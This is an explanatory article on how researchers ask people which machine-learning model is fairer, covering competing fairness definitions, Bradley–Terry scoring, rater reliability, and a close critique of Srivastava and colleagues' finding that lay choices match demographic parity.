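# Asking people which model is fairer: comparison methods and the reliability of the answers

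## What is a person asked to judge, and what makes the answer reliable?

Banks and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan or who waits for trial in jail. Computer scientists have proposed many fairness definitions, which are formulas for when a model's decisions count as fair, but the same model can be fair under one definition and unfair under another. Some researchers therefore show members of the public the decisions of two or more models, or the treatment of two individuals, and ask which is fairer. Collecting judgements by a set procedure like this is called elicitation. Researchers use the answers to choose a definition, train models, or score existing models.

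### Ten loan applicants and two models

Suppose a bank has ten applicants, five from group X and five from group Y. In the table, a true label of 1 means the applicant would repay the loan, and a prediction of 1 means the model approves the applicant.

| Applicant | True label | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
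| Y1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The models differ only on Y4, who would repay, and Y5, who would not. Model 1 refuses both and Model 2 approves both, so each makes one mistake in group Y. Each also makes one mistake in group X, by approving X3. Both models are therefore 80% accurate in each group.

Now put the two models to a respondent as a paired choice, a question that shows two options and asks for one of them. Which model is fairer? Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, used tables of ten people much like this one to compare four group definitions, each of which requires some rate to be equal across groups:

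| Definition | What must be equal in each group | Model 1 (X, Y) | Model 2 (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of everyone predicted positive | 60%, 60% | 60%, 100% |
| Error parity | Share of predictions that are wrong | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| False negative rate parity | Among the truly positive, share predicted negative | 0%, 25% | 0%, 0% |
| False discovery rate parity | Among those predicted positive, share truly negative | 33%, 0% | 33%, 20% |

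Model 2 fails demographic parity because it approves everyone in Y but only three of the five people in X. Model 1 fails false negative rate parity because it rejects Y4, who would have repaid, but rejects no one in X who would have repaid. Error parity does not distinguish between the models. Both fail false discovery rate parity, Model 2 by the smaller margin.

A single choice is weak evidence of which definition of fairness a respondent holds. Someone who picks Model 2 as the fairer might care about false negatives or about false discoveries, and someone indifferent between the models on error parity might pick either. Srivastava and colleagues therefore gave each participant a series of tables, choosing each new one based on the participant's earlier answers. They also kept the two models in every pair equally accurate, so that accuracy could not drive the choice.

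Demographic parity is the easiest of the four to check because it ignores the true labels, which is also the main complaint against it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that it lets a lender accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, so long as the percentages match. Model 1 does this on a small scale. It approves 60% of each group by approving X3, who would default, and refusing Y4, who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro propose equal opportunity instead, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. This is equivalent to false negative rate parity, since the false negative rate is the share of those people who are refused.

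Who a false negative hurts depends on the setting. In lending, it hurts a creditworthy person who is refused a loan. In crime prediction, the "positive" label means that a defendant will reoffend, so a false negative is a mistake in the defendant's favour.

Individual fairness instead requires that people who are alike in relevant respects be treated alike, whatever happens to the group averages. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines this using a number d(x, y) between 0 and 1 for how different persons x and y are with respect to the task. A model that assigns chances of approval is fair if the chances of any two people differ by no more than d(x, y). Two applicants at distance 0.1 may have approval chances of 70% and 62%, but not 70% and 50%. Somebody has to supply the distances, and Dwork and colleagues count justifying access to such a measure among the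 most challenging parts of their framework. The ten-person table cannot test this definition because it gives no income or credit history, so nobody can tell whether X3 and Y4 looked alike to the bank.

### Why the definitions conflict

In group X, 40% of applicants would repay, and in group Y 80% would. These shares are the base rates, and the trouble comes from their being different. Consider the share of a group that both gets a loan and repays it. One can count it in two ways:

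approval rate × (1 − false discovery rate) = base rate × (1 − false negative rate)

For group Y under Model 1, this equation is 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 × 0.75. If both groups had the same approval rate, false discovery rate and false negative rate, they would also have the same base rate, unless the model approved nobody who would repay. The base rates are 40% and 80%, so no useful model can satisfy demographic parity, false negative rate parity and false discovery rate parity together.

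Some combinations remain possible. A model that approved X1, X3, Y1 and Y2 would meet demographic parity, error parity and false negative rate parity at once, but it would be only 60% accurate and turn away three of the six people who would repay. Hardt and colleagues point out that a perfect model would break demographic parity, because its approval rates would equal the groups' differing base rates.

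The best-known form of the conflict came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that makes the score, replied that among defendants rated high risk, the share who went on to reoffend was similar in the two groups. Both were right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, with an equation in which p is the base rate and PPV, the positive predictive value, is one minus the false discovery rate:

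false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

In the Florida data behind the dispute, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, and with PPV and the false negative rate equal across groups, the equation gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: a score means the same probability in each group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group, and people who turn out negative also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. They can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal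 or prediction is nearly perfect.

One way to soften the result, from *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), is to apply the first kind of condition to the scores and equal error rates to the yes-or-no decisions made from them, so that no single output has to meet both. Someone still has to decide which conditions matter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases that choice on how the output is used. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates may matter most for a decision to detain someone.

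Mathematics does not determine which definition of fairness to use. Srivastava and colleagues argue that because predictions affect people's lives, the right definition for a setting is the one that matches people's idea of fairness there. They call their approach descriptive because it reports what people think is fair, not what they ought to think. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, interpret the dispute over definitions as a dispute about values, conducted in mathematical terms that exclude many of the people affected. They call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that it can be understood in several ways that can conflict. If they are right, a survey may well find several answers among the public too.

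### From a choice to a number

Studies use four main question formats. In the first, respondents compare two models, as above. In the second, they compare two individuals, such as two loan applicants with their incomes and repayment records, and judge how the lender should treat them. In the third, a rating task, they score each option on a fixed scale. For example, *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) had 85 people rate three cancer-prediction models from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). In the fourth, a ranking task, they put three or more options in order. Ranking tasks are easy to confuse with studies that ask people to judge a ranking. *Balancing Act* (Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues, 2024), for example, asked 480 people to rate how fair a ranked list of scholarship students was.

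Ratings arrive as numbers. Choices have to be turned into numbers, and for that the researcher needs a response model, an assumed formula for the probability of each answer given what the respondent values. The standard one for paired choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score u and supposes that the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores:

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = u(A) − u(B)

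If A has a perceived-fairness score of 1 and B has a score of 0, the odds of choosing A over B are e to the power 1, or about 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. In practice, researchers estimate the difference in scores from people's choices. If 80 of 100 respondents choose A over B, the odds are 4 to 1 and the estimated difference is ln 4, about 1.39. Because these differences add up, researchers can also predict the result of a comparison that nobody has made. If B scores 1 higher than a third option, C, then A scores 2.39 higher than C, and about 92% of respondents should prefer A to C.

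The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as scores of 101 and 100. A high score shows that respondents preferred an option to the others in the study, but they may still think all of them are unfair. A seven-point rating at least lets people say so.

The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that one score per option is enough to describe all preferences. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each with its own choice probability, and that the model describes them all with n − 1 free numbers. For ten options, that is 45 probabilities from nine numbers. Bradley–Terry breaks down if preferences run in a circle. If three equal camps of respondents order three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B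 to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry's best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. The circle arises because the camps value different things, not because any respondent is confused. Fang and colleagues describe mixture versions that allow each camp its own scores, though these are notoriously hard to analyse. They also cover the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the formula to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best option overall and then of the best among those left.

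A second ambiguity matters more for what follows. A 73% probability of choosing A might mean that every respondent would choose A about 73 times in 100, or that 73% of respondents would always choose A and the rest never would. If each person answers only once, the data look the same in both cases.

### Would the person say it again?

Jacobs and Wallach borrow two questions about measurements from the social sciences: "can it be repeated?" (reliability) and "is it right?" (validity). When people do the measuring, reliability becomes two questions, because the measurement can be repeated with the same person or with someone else.

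Asking the same person again measures test–retest reliability, which is how closely measurements of one thing, taken at different times, agree when the thing itself has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching quality scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Real teaching seldom improves that fast, so the model is suspect. It is harder to tell whether an opinion has changed, because a respondent who reverses an earlier answer may have been careless or may have reconsidered.

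For paired choices, a useful measure is response stability, the share of repeated presentations on which a person gives their own most frequent answer. Someone who sees the same pair five times and chooses A four times has a stability of 80%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because stability cannot fall below 50% with two options, and a person who tossed a coin each time would average 69% over five presentations. Stability should therefore be reported alongside the average expected from random choice.

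### Would someone else say it?

Rater agreement is how often different people give the same answer. A study can separately measure how often a person's answers match their own earlier ones. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) measured both for people labelling social influence techniques in text. It compared the annotators with one another, and it compared each annotator's labels for the same texts before and after the main task.

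Suppose two respondents hold exactly the same view of fairness, but each answers contrary to it 15% of the time through inattention. They will give the same answer on about 75% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15²). An analyst who looked only at agreement between them could mistake the other quarter for a difference in values.

Raw agreement also includes matches that come about by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives as

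κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and Pₑ is the share to expect by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. Say two respondents judge ten pairs, each pair setting a simple model against a complex one. Both choose the simple model on six pairs, both choose the complex one on two, and they split on the other two, one each way. They agree on 80%. Each chose the simple model seven times in ten, so chance alone would produce 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% agreement. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

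Correcting for chance can make kappa low even when people nearly always agree. If the same two people agree on the simple model for eight pairs and split on the other two, each choosing the simple model once, raw agreement is still 80%. But each person now chooses the simple model nine times in ten, so expected agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to −0.11. James calls this the kappa paradox and points to alternatives, such as Gwet's AC1, that behave better when one answer dominates. Bennett's S, an older coefficient, assumes that chance favours every answer equally and gives 0.60 in both examples.

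A published agreement figure means little without its formula and the raw percentages. Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two people, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing answers, which helps when each respondent sees only some of the pairs. Researchers often describe the results with labels such as "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that not all researchers accept the cut-offs.

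Low agreement also has more than one cause. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on data labelling and interviewed ten researchers who do it. They distinguish five sources of problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. Each needs a different remedy. A clearer table helps a respondent who misread the first one, but not one who read it correctly and holds a different view of fairness.

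### Is it a judgement of fairness?

An answer is valid if it measures the judgement it is meant to measure. Neither stability nor agreement guarantees this. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators may agree while all misreading the concept in the same way, and that the field still commonly treats agreement as its main sign of quality.

The ten-person table shows how this could happen with fairness. A respondent who skips the true labels and only counts approvals will call Model 2 unfair every time, because it approves five people in Y and three in X. A respondent who reads everything and concludes that fairness requires equal approval rates will give the same answer. If a hundred respondents all skipped the labels, their answers would be perfectly stable and in perfect agreement, and a researcher would mistakenly record them all as supporters of demographic parity.

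Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, which a researcher establishes with several kinds of evidence, three of which suit this problem. Content validity means that the question covers the idea it is supposed to cover, and for a contested idea such as fairness the researcher must first say which understanding is meant. Convergent validity means that the answers agree with other good measures of the same thing, for instance that people who pick Model 1 in a paired choice also give it the higher rating. Discriminant validity means that the answers do not reflect something else, such as a liking for accuracy or for generous lenders. A simple check of discriminant validity would be to change the true labels, keep the predictions the same, and see whether anyone's answer changes. A respondent who did not read the labels would not notice the change, but a sincere believer in demographic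 parity would also have no reason to switch, so the researcher would still need to ask people why they chose as they did.

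## Which definition of fairness do people's choices between models follow?

Before collecting any data, Srivastava and colleagues registered a different prediction for each setting. For crime prediction, they expected most people's choices to fit equal false negative or false positive rates, because ProPublica had complained about error rates in the COMPAS dispute. For medical prediction, they expected most people's choices to fit equal accuracy, because medical studies have drawn largely on white men. Instead, most people's choices in both settings fitted demographic parity, the only one of the four definitions that doesn't depend on whether predictions are right.

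Later researchers have relied on findings like this one. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), for instance, scores the decisions of people working with a model by demographic parity, partly because earlier research found that demographic parity captures lay perceptions of fairness better than competing measures. Whether the finding justifies that use depends on what twenty answers can show about a person.

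### What the participants saw

Srivastava and colleagues recruited 100 workers for each of two scenarios through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The scenarios were predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime and predicting skin cancer. Each worker earned five dollars for answering at most 20 questions. Every question showed a ten-person table like the one for the loan applicants, with colours marking each person's race and gender. Workers chose which algorithm was "more discriminatory", a word that may influence the answer, and then had to explain their choice in a text box.

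The two algorithms were always equally accurate, and a separate survey in the same paper covered how people trade accuracy against equality. Before participants saw a table, they read an introduction to the scenario that described the harm errors can do. A defendant wrongly predicted to reoffend may face a longer sentence, and a patient wrongly labelled low-risk may be less likely to survive.

The same ten people appeared throughout. *Opportunities for a More Interdisciplinary Approach to Perceptions of Fairness* (Dasch, Rice and colleagues, 2020), a critique from psychologists and computer scientists, lists them as three white men, two white women, two Black men and three Black women. With five people of each race and five of each sex, equal numbers meant equal rates, so anyone comparing the races or the sexes could check demographic parity by counting. The other definitions took more work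 to check and depended on very few people. For example, if only one person in a group of two is actually positive, the group's false negative rate can only be 0% or 100%.

### Measuring how far a model falls short

Most models violate every definition to some degree, so the method needs a measure of how badly. Srivastava and colleagues chose the generalized entropy index, which economists developed to measure income inequality. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) had already proposed it for algorithms, replacing each person's income with the benefit that person receives from the model's decision. One attraction of the index is that it splits into inequality between groups and inequality within them. Srivastava and colleagues fed it only the group rates, so inequality within a group played no part. Their version is

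E = (1/2n) × Σ [(b/μ)² − 1]

where n is the number of groups, b is a group's rate under the definition in question, μ is the average of those rates, and the sum runs over the groups.

In the loan example, Model 2 approves 60% of group X and 100% of group Y. The average is 80%, so the groups' ratios to the average are 0.75 and 1.25, their squares are 0.5625 and 1.5625, and the index is (0.5625 + 1.5625 − 2)/4, or about 0.031. Model 1 approves 60% of each group, so its index is 0. The index also satisfies the principle of transfers, listed in *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022), which requires measured inequality to fall when some benefit moves from a better-off party to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. If Model 2's approval rates moved to 70% and 90%, its index would fall to 0.008.

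Dividing by the average makes this a measure of relative inequality, which suits incomes better than error rates. Few people would call error rates of 0% and 1% more unequal than error rates of 10% and 100%, but the first pair scores 0.5, the highest value possible with two groups, and the second scores only 0.33.

The index also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. Model 2's approval rates of 60% and 100% give an index of 0.031, but the refusal rates for the same decisions, 40% and 0%, give 0.5. Whether demographic parity holds does not depend on this choice, because approval rates are equal exactly when refusal rates are.

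### One answer, step by step

The method starts by giving each of the four definitions a probability of 25%, known as a uniform prior. It then needs a response model, and Srivastava and colleagues used the softmax function. For a person who holds a given definition,

P(names Model 2) = e^E₂ / (e^E₁ + e^E₂)

where E₁ and E₂ are the two models' index values under that definition. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the index as the score. The more unequal model is the likelier answer, but never a certain one.

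After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every definition by the probability it gave to that answer, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a respondent looks at the loan table and names Model 2 as the more discriminatory:

| Definition | Index, Model 1 | Index, Model 2 | Chance of naming Model 2 | Probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0.031 | 0.508 | 0.287 |
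| Error parity | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.282 |
| False discovery rate parity | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.385 | 0.217 |
| False negative rate parity | 0.5 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.213 |

(Model 2 has no false negatives in either group, which makes its last index 0 divided by 0. The table treats two zero rates as perfectly equal.)

Demographic parity rises only from 25% to 28.7%. Model 1 satisfies it exactly and Model 2 plainly does not, yet under the formula a committed believer in it would name Model 2 only 50.8% of the time. Real believers would surely do so more often. Response models of this kind often multiply the scores by a constant that sets how reliably people act on their own view. Srivastava and colleagues give no such constant in the main text or the appendix. With a constant of 10, the same answer would put demographic parity at 53% and leave false discovery and false negative parity below 1% each.

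Here too, using refusal rates instead of approval rates changes the results. The chance that a believer in demographic parity names Model 2 rises from 0.508 to 0.622, and the probability of demographic parity after the answer rises from 0.287 to 0.330. Srivastava and colleagues call their response model one reasonable choice among many, which seems right, but how meaningful their later 80% threshold for a match is depends on that model's formula.

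### Choosing the next question

Most of the 9,262 possible questions in the researchers' bank would have been nearly useless for any one person. For the loan table, for example, demographic parity predicts the answer "Model 2" with probability 0.508, and error parity predicts it with probability 0.500. Someone who believes in demographic parity would have to see this table roughly 11,000 times before their answers made demographic parity four times as probable as error parity. About 11 times would be enough if the two definitions disagreed as much as the formula allows with two groups.

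Srivastava and colleagues therefore chose questions adaptively, using a method called EC² (equivalence class edge cutting). Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) developed it in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* for finding the right hypothesis through costly and unreliable tests. The method considers every possible complete record of a person's answers to all the questions. Each record fits one definition best, so the records fall into four classes. A line, or edge, connects every two records from different classes, and its weight is the product of their probabilities. An answer rules out the records that contradict it and cuts the edges attached to them. At each step, the method chooses the question expected to cut the most weight. Once no edges remain, all the remaining records fit the same definition.

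Golovin and colleagues show that always asking the question that eliminates the most records can lead to unnecessary questions. Suppose there are 100 equally likely records, of which 99 belong to one class and the last to another, and each question asks whether one particular record is the true one. Asking about the last record settles the class at once. A method that only eliminates records would not prioritize that question and would take about 50 questions on average, mostly to separate records that lead to the same conclusion.

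With 9,262 two-way questions there are 2 to the power 9,262 possible records, far too many to list. Srivastava and colleagues used a fast approximation, also from Golovin and colleagues, that works with the definitions directly. It scores each question by

Σₒ P(o) × Σᵢ P(hᵢ | o)² − Σᵢ P(hᵢ)²

where o is one of the two possible answers, hᵢ is a definition, and all the probabilities take account of the answers so far. The sum of squares is the chance that two random draws from the current probabilities would pick the same definition. It is 0.25 at the start and reaches 1 when one definition is certain, so the score is the expected progress toward certainty. As a first question, the loan table scores about 0.004. The highest score possible with two groups is about 0.015, for a table that sets two definitions against the other two as sharply as the index allows.

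Golovin and colleagues proved that EC² needs at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best possible strategy, where p is the probability of the least likely record. With this many records, the multiplier is above 12,000, which is more than the number of questions in the bank, and the proof does not cover the approximation. The better evidence for adaptive selection comes from practical tests. Golovin and colleagues tried the approximation on 11 people choosing between lotteries, to see which of four economic theories described each person, and 30 questions were enough to classify them. Srivastava and colleagues simulated a participant for each fairness definition, who answered according to the response model. One definition stood out after about 20 adaptive questions, compared with at least 600 when the questions were in random order.

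These simulations show that the method identifies a person's definition of fairness when it is one of the four and the person answers as the formula assumes. They do not cover people who hold some other definition.

### What the choices matched

Srivastava and colleagues counted a participant as matching a definition if its final probability was above 80%. They later repeated the study with 50 new people in each scenario, leaving out demographic parity and adding false positive rate parity and false omission rate parity. False positive rate parity means that, among people whose true label is negative, the same share is predicted positive in each group. False omission rate parity means that, among people predicted negative, the same share has a positive true label in each group.

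| Definition | Crime | Skin cancer | Crime, rerun | Skin cancer, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% | not listed | not listed |
| Error parity | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| False discovery rate parity | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| False negative rate parity | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| False positive rate parity | not listed | not listed | 32% | 18% |
| False omission rate parity | not listed | not listed | 0% | 0% |
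| No match | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

The main result is too lopsided for any plausible sampling error to overturn. It also varied little between groups of participants. In the crime scenario, demographic parity matched the choices of 78% of women and 79% of men, and of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives, though fewer than one in five participants were conservative.

The failed prediction about crime concerned false negative or false positive rates, but the main experiment did not list false positive rates. When the rerun added them and removed demographic parity, the two error-rate definitions together matched the choices of half the participants. Equal error rates may therefore have been many people's second choice, after demographic parity.

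### Can a simple rule pass for a principle?

A probability of 80% for demographic parity measures how well it explains a person's answers compared with three rival definitions, not how well it describes the person's view overall. To rise from 25% to 80%, a definition has to make the person's answers 12 times as probable as the rivals do on average. Over 20 questions, that requires an advantage of only about 13% per answer, as when one definition gives each answer a probability of 0.53 and the others give it 0.47. Someone whose real view is not on the list can therefore still be matched to the nearest listed definition. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed at least one of the notions represents human judgement well. It would be useful to report, alongside the 80% figure, the share of each person's answers that the matched definition predicts correctly.

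Demographic parity is especially prone to this problem because anyone who looks only at the predictions, and finds the same model worse, will give the same answers. Some respondents may simply ignore the labels. Others may want equal *numbers* of positive predictions regardless of group size, which is a different principle but gives the same answers as demographic parity when each group has five people. More questions of the same kind cannot distinguish these respondents from people who believe in demographic parity, however the software chooses the questions.

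Asking whether a perfectly accurate model is fair might separate people who believe in demographic parity from people who merely overlooked the labels. When base rates differ between groups, believers have to call even a perfect model unfair, which people who had overlooked the labels would probably be unwilling to do. The experiment could not include this question because it paired only models of equal accuracy, and two perfect models make identical predictions. At least one participant raised it unprompted, writing in the feedback, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

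Srivastava and colleagues anticipated some of these worries, and their replies differ in strength.

They simulated participants who answered at random and found that demographic parity was not very likely to come out on top. This matters because demographic parity and error parity both predict close to even choices in the loan table, so random answers there would gradually favour them over the two definitions that make firmer predictions. The simulation suggests that the actual questions did not favour demographic parity in this way, and it rules out careless clicking as an explanation for the 80%. But it does not rule out that participants were counting positive predictions, because that habit is systematic and random answers imitate it poorly.

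The written explanations are harder to interpret. Some participants clearly read the labels. One matched to false negative parity noted that two white males who did reoffend had both been predicted not to, and one matched to error parity wrote that an algorithm "made more correct decisions for white people." An unmatched participant cited false negatives and then accuracy, which fits the failure to find a match. In the large group matched to demographic parity, the typical explanation was "It expected only black females to reoffend", and Srivastava and colleagues describe one such participant as "addressing the predictions without considering ground truth labels." They count this as support, but a person who had not looked at the labels would write the same thing. Dasch and colleagues note more generally that researchers can use such explanations to find possible causes to test in later experiments,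 but not to establish why people chose as they did.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested a different screen on a smaller scale, and the results offer a third reply. Two drop-down menus replaced the text box. Participants picked the characteristic on which the algorithm discriminated most (race, gender or both together) and then the measure on which it did so, with the disparity on every measure already calculated and displayed. If people had been choosing demographic parity because the other rates were too much trouble to calculate, it should have matched fewer of them here. In the crime scenario it still matched 17 out of 20 people, which is the best single piece of evidence that the crime result reflects more than ease of calculation. In the skin cancer scenario, however, it matched 9 out of 20. Srivastava and colleagues say that a majority still followed demographic parity on the new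 screen, which is true of the two scenarios combined but not of skin cancer alone. With 20 people, the true share for skin cancer could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. Still, a drop from 73% to 45% would happen by chance only a few times in a hundred, so some of the original skin cancer matches may well have depended on what was easy to see.

The remaining evidence is the rerun without demographic parity, in which about half the participants matched no definition. Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that demographic parity had been the right description. It is reassuring that the method can find no match, because the original matches would have looked worthless if it had confidently assigned most people to some other definition. But the rerun also differed from the original in using the drop-down menus and listing five definitions instead of four. Each definition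 therefore started at 20% instead of 25%, and needed answers 16 times as probable as under its rivals, not 12, to pass the same threshold. More importantly, people who only count positive predictions would have lost their match just as people who believe in demographic parity did. Some of them may even account for the new matches to false positive parity, since a model that flags more people in one group will often flag more of them wrongly.

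The replies are good evidence that most participants, especially in the crime scenario, were responding to who received positive predictions rather than to who was wrongly judged. They are much weaker evidence that these people would endorse demographic parity if someone explained what it permits. The small gap between liberals and conservatives is faint evidence that participants shared a way of reading the table rather than a considered principle about equal outcomes, which one might expect to divide people by politics.

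### Other lists, other winners

When researchers explain the definitions and ask people to pick one, demographic parity is less popular. In *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of four countries about hiring and two kinds of award, and analysed the 1,533 who got at least half of the comprehension questions right. The most frequent choice in Japan and the United States was equal opportunity. In China it was equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates as well as equal opportunity. In France it was "quantitative parity", meaning equal numbers of positive predictions regardless of group size. The French result gives some support to the worry about groups of five, because many people pick equal numbers when it is an option, and much of that preference would have been counted as demographic parity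 in Srivastava and colleagues' tables.

In *Utility on the brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) found something similar with 109 science and engineering students in Zurich, who judged how an employment agency allocated places on a job-coaching programme. The students chose among four criteria, described in neutral terms. In the end, 48 chose equal opportunity and only 22 chose demographic parity. Some students had first worked through a guided exercise about who benefits and who deserves to, but those without guidance most often chose equal accuracy. Kandul and colleagues attribute the field's mixed findings partly to context and partly to method, in particular whether researchers spell out the definitions or infer them from people's choices between outputs.

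Method cannot fully explain these differences, however. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) also inferred definitions from people's judgements, using ratings of a model that helps place donor kidneys. Of the six definitions it compared, equal accuracy received the most weight for all three characteristics considered, which included age and gender. Equal opportunity, which American and Japanese respondents preferred in the international survey, came last. So even among studies that infer the definition, the preferred one changes with the setting, the form of the question and the definitions being compared.

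The set of models a study offers can determine which definition of fairness people's choices appear to follow. In the cancer-prediction study by Tong and colleagues, the three models differed only in how accurate they were for each race. Participants never learned what share of each race received a positive prediction, so their choices could not have shown support for demographic parity, however many of them believed in it.

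Both kinds of result may be true of the same people. A person might choose equal opportunity from a list of explained principles and then, when shown ten coloured figures and two rows of predictions, call the model that flags mostly Black women discriminatory. A study could test this directly by giving the same participants both tasks in the same scenario, with groups of unequal size and some tables in which one model is perfect. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions…* (2019) also asks people pairwise questions, but uses the answers to construct a definition for the specific setting instead of choosing from a list that researchers wrote in advance.

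## How is the weight people give to fairness against accuracy measured?

Because their main experiment held accuracy equal, Srivastava and colleagues used a separate survey to ask how much accuracy people would give up for equality. It offered three hypothetical models:

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 94% | 89% | 99% | 10 points |
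| Middle | 91% | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Equal | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0 |

Respondents picked the model they found more desirable "from a moral standpoint". The survey covered medicine and criminal justice, with a high-stakes and a low-stakes version of each. In medicine, the models predicted skin cancer (high stakes) or the severity of flu (low stakes). In criminal justice, their predictions affected time in prison (high stakes) or the amount of bail (low stakes). In both settings, respondents gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality when the stakes were high, as Srivastava and colleagues had predicted.

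### What a choice among three models reveals

The equal model is less accurate for both groups than the model with the highest overall accuracy, by three points for women and 13 points for men. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it brings equality without benefiting anyone. A respondent who wanted to help women would choose the middle model, the only one that raises accuracy for them, from 89% to 90%. People who choose the equal model either value equality enough to accept a loss for both groups or have overlooked that women lose too.

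A simple formula turns the choice into a weight. Suppose a person prefers the model with the lowest value of

(1 − λ) × error rate + λ × gap

where λ is 0 for someone who cares only about errors and 1 for someone who cares only about the gap. The most accurate model scores 6(1 − λ) + 10λ, the middle one 9(1 − λ) + 2λ, and the equal one 14(1 − λ). The most accurate model wins if λ is below 0.27, the equal model wins if λ is above 0.71, and the middle model wins in between. One choice therefore places a person's λ only within a wide range.

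The formula also doesn't explain why stakes affected people's answers. If every error became ten times as harmful, the errors and the gap would both matter ten times as much, and the best model would stay the same. Respondents' concern for equality evidently did not grow in proportion to their concern about errors. Perhaps they found levelling down harder to accept when the eight extra mistakes per hundred patients could be fatal. But the versions differed in other ways. The prison question mentioned crimes that a better prediction could have prevented, while the bail question mentioned only a defendant's needless $2,000 payment.

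*People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) widens the range of settings studied. It presents a trade-off between fairness and accuracy in prison, mortgage, job and insurance scenarios, with four possible answers to each. In every scenario, some answers were significantly more popular than others, but this does not show how much accuracy people would give up for a given gain in fairness.

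### Realistic models with mixed faults

In the three-model survey, accuracy falls neatly as the gap closes. Real models often have several faults at once. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, asked 502 Mechanical Turk workers about models that decide which defendants get bail. Each worker compared two models. One treated Black and white defendants equally on one property and unequally on another, and the other model did the reverse. There were four properties:

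| Property | Unequal version | Equal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% and 53% | 61% |
| Share granted bail | 65% and 41% | 53% |
| False positive rate (mistaken denial of bail) | 45% and 24% | 35% |
| Race | Model uses it | Model does not use it |

Harrison and colleagues took some of these rates from the COMPAS data and invented the rest. The four properties make six pairs, and in each pair either Black or white defendants could be the disadvantaged group, so there were 12 conditions with about 42 workers each.

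Only three of the twelve conditions produced a statistically significant preference, and all three favoured equal false positive rates. When Black defendants were disadvantaged, 57% of workers preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy and 18% preferred the opposite. When white defendants were disadvantaged, the split was 54% to 15%. Workers also preferred equal false positive rates to equal chances of bail, by 47% to 16%, when white defendants were disadvantaged, but had no clear preference when Black defendants were. In each of the other nine conditions, at least 24% of workers favoured each option, so a developer who followed the majority would still displease many people.

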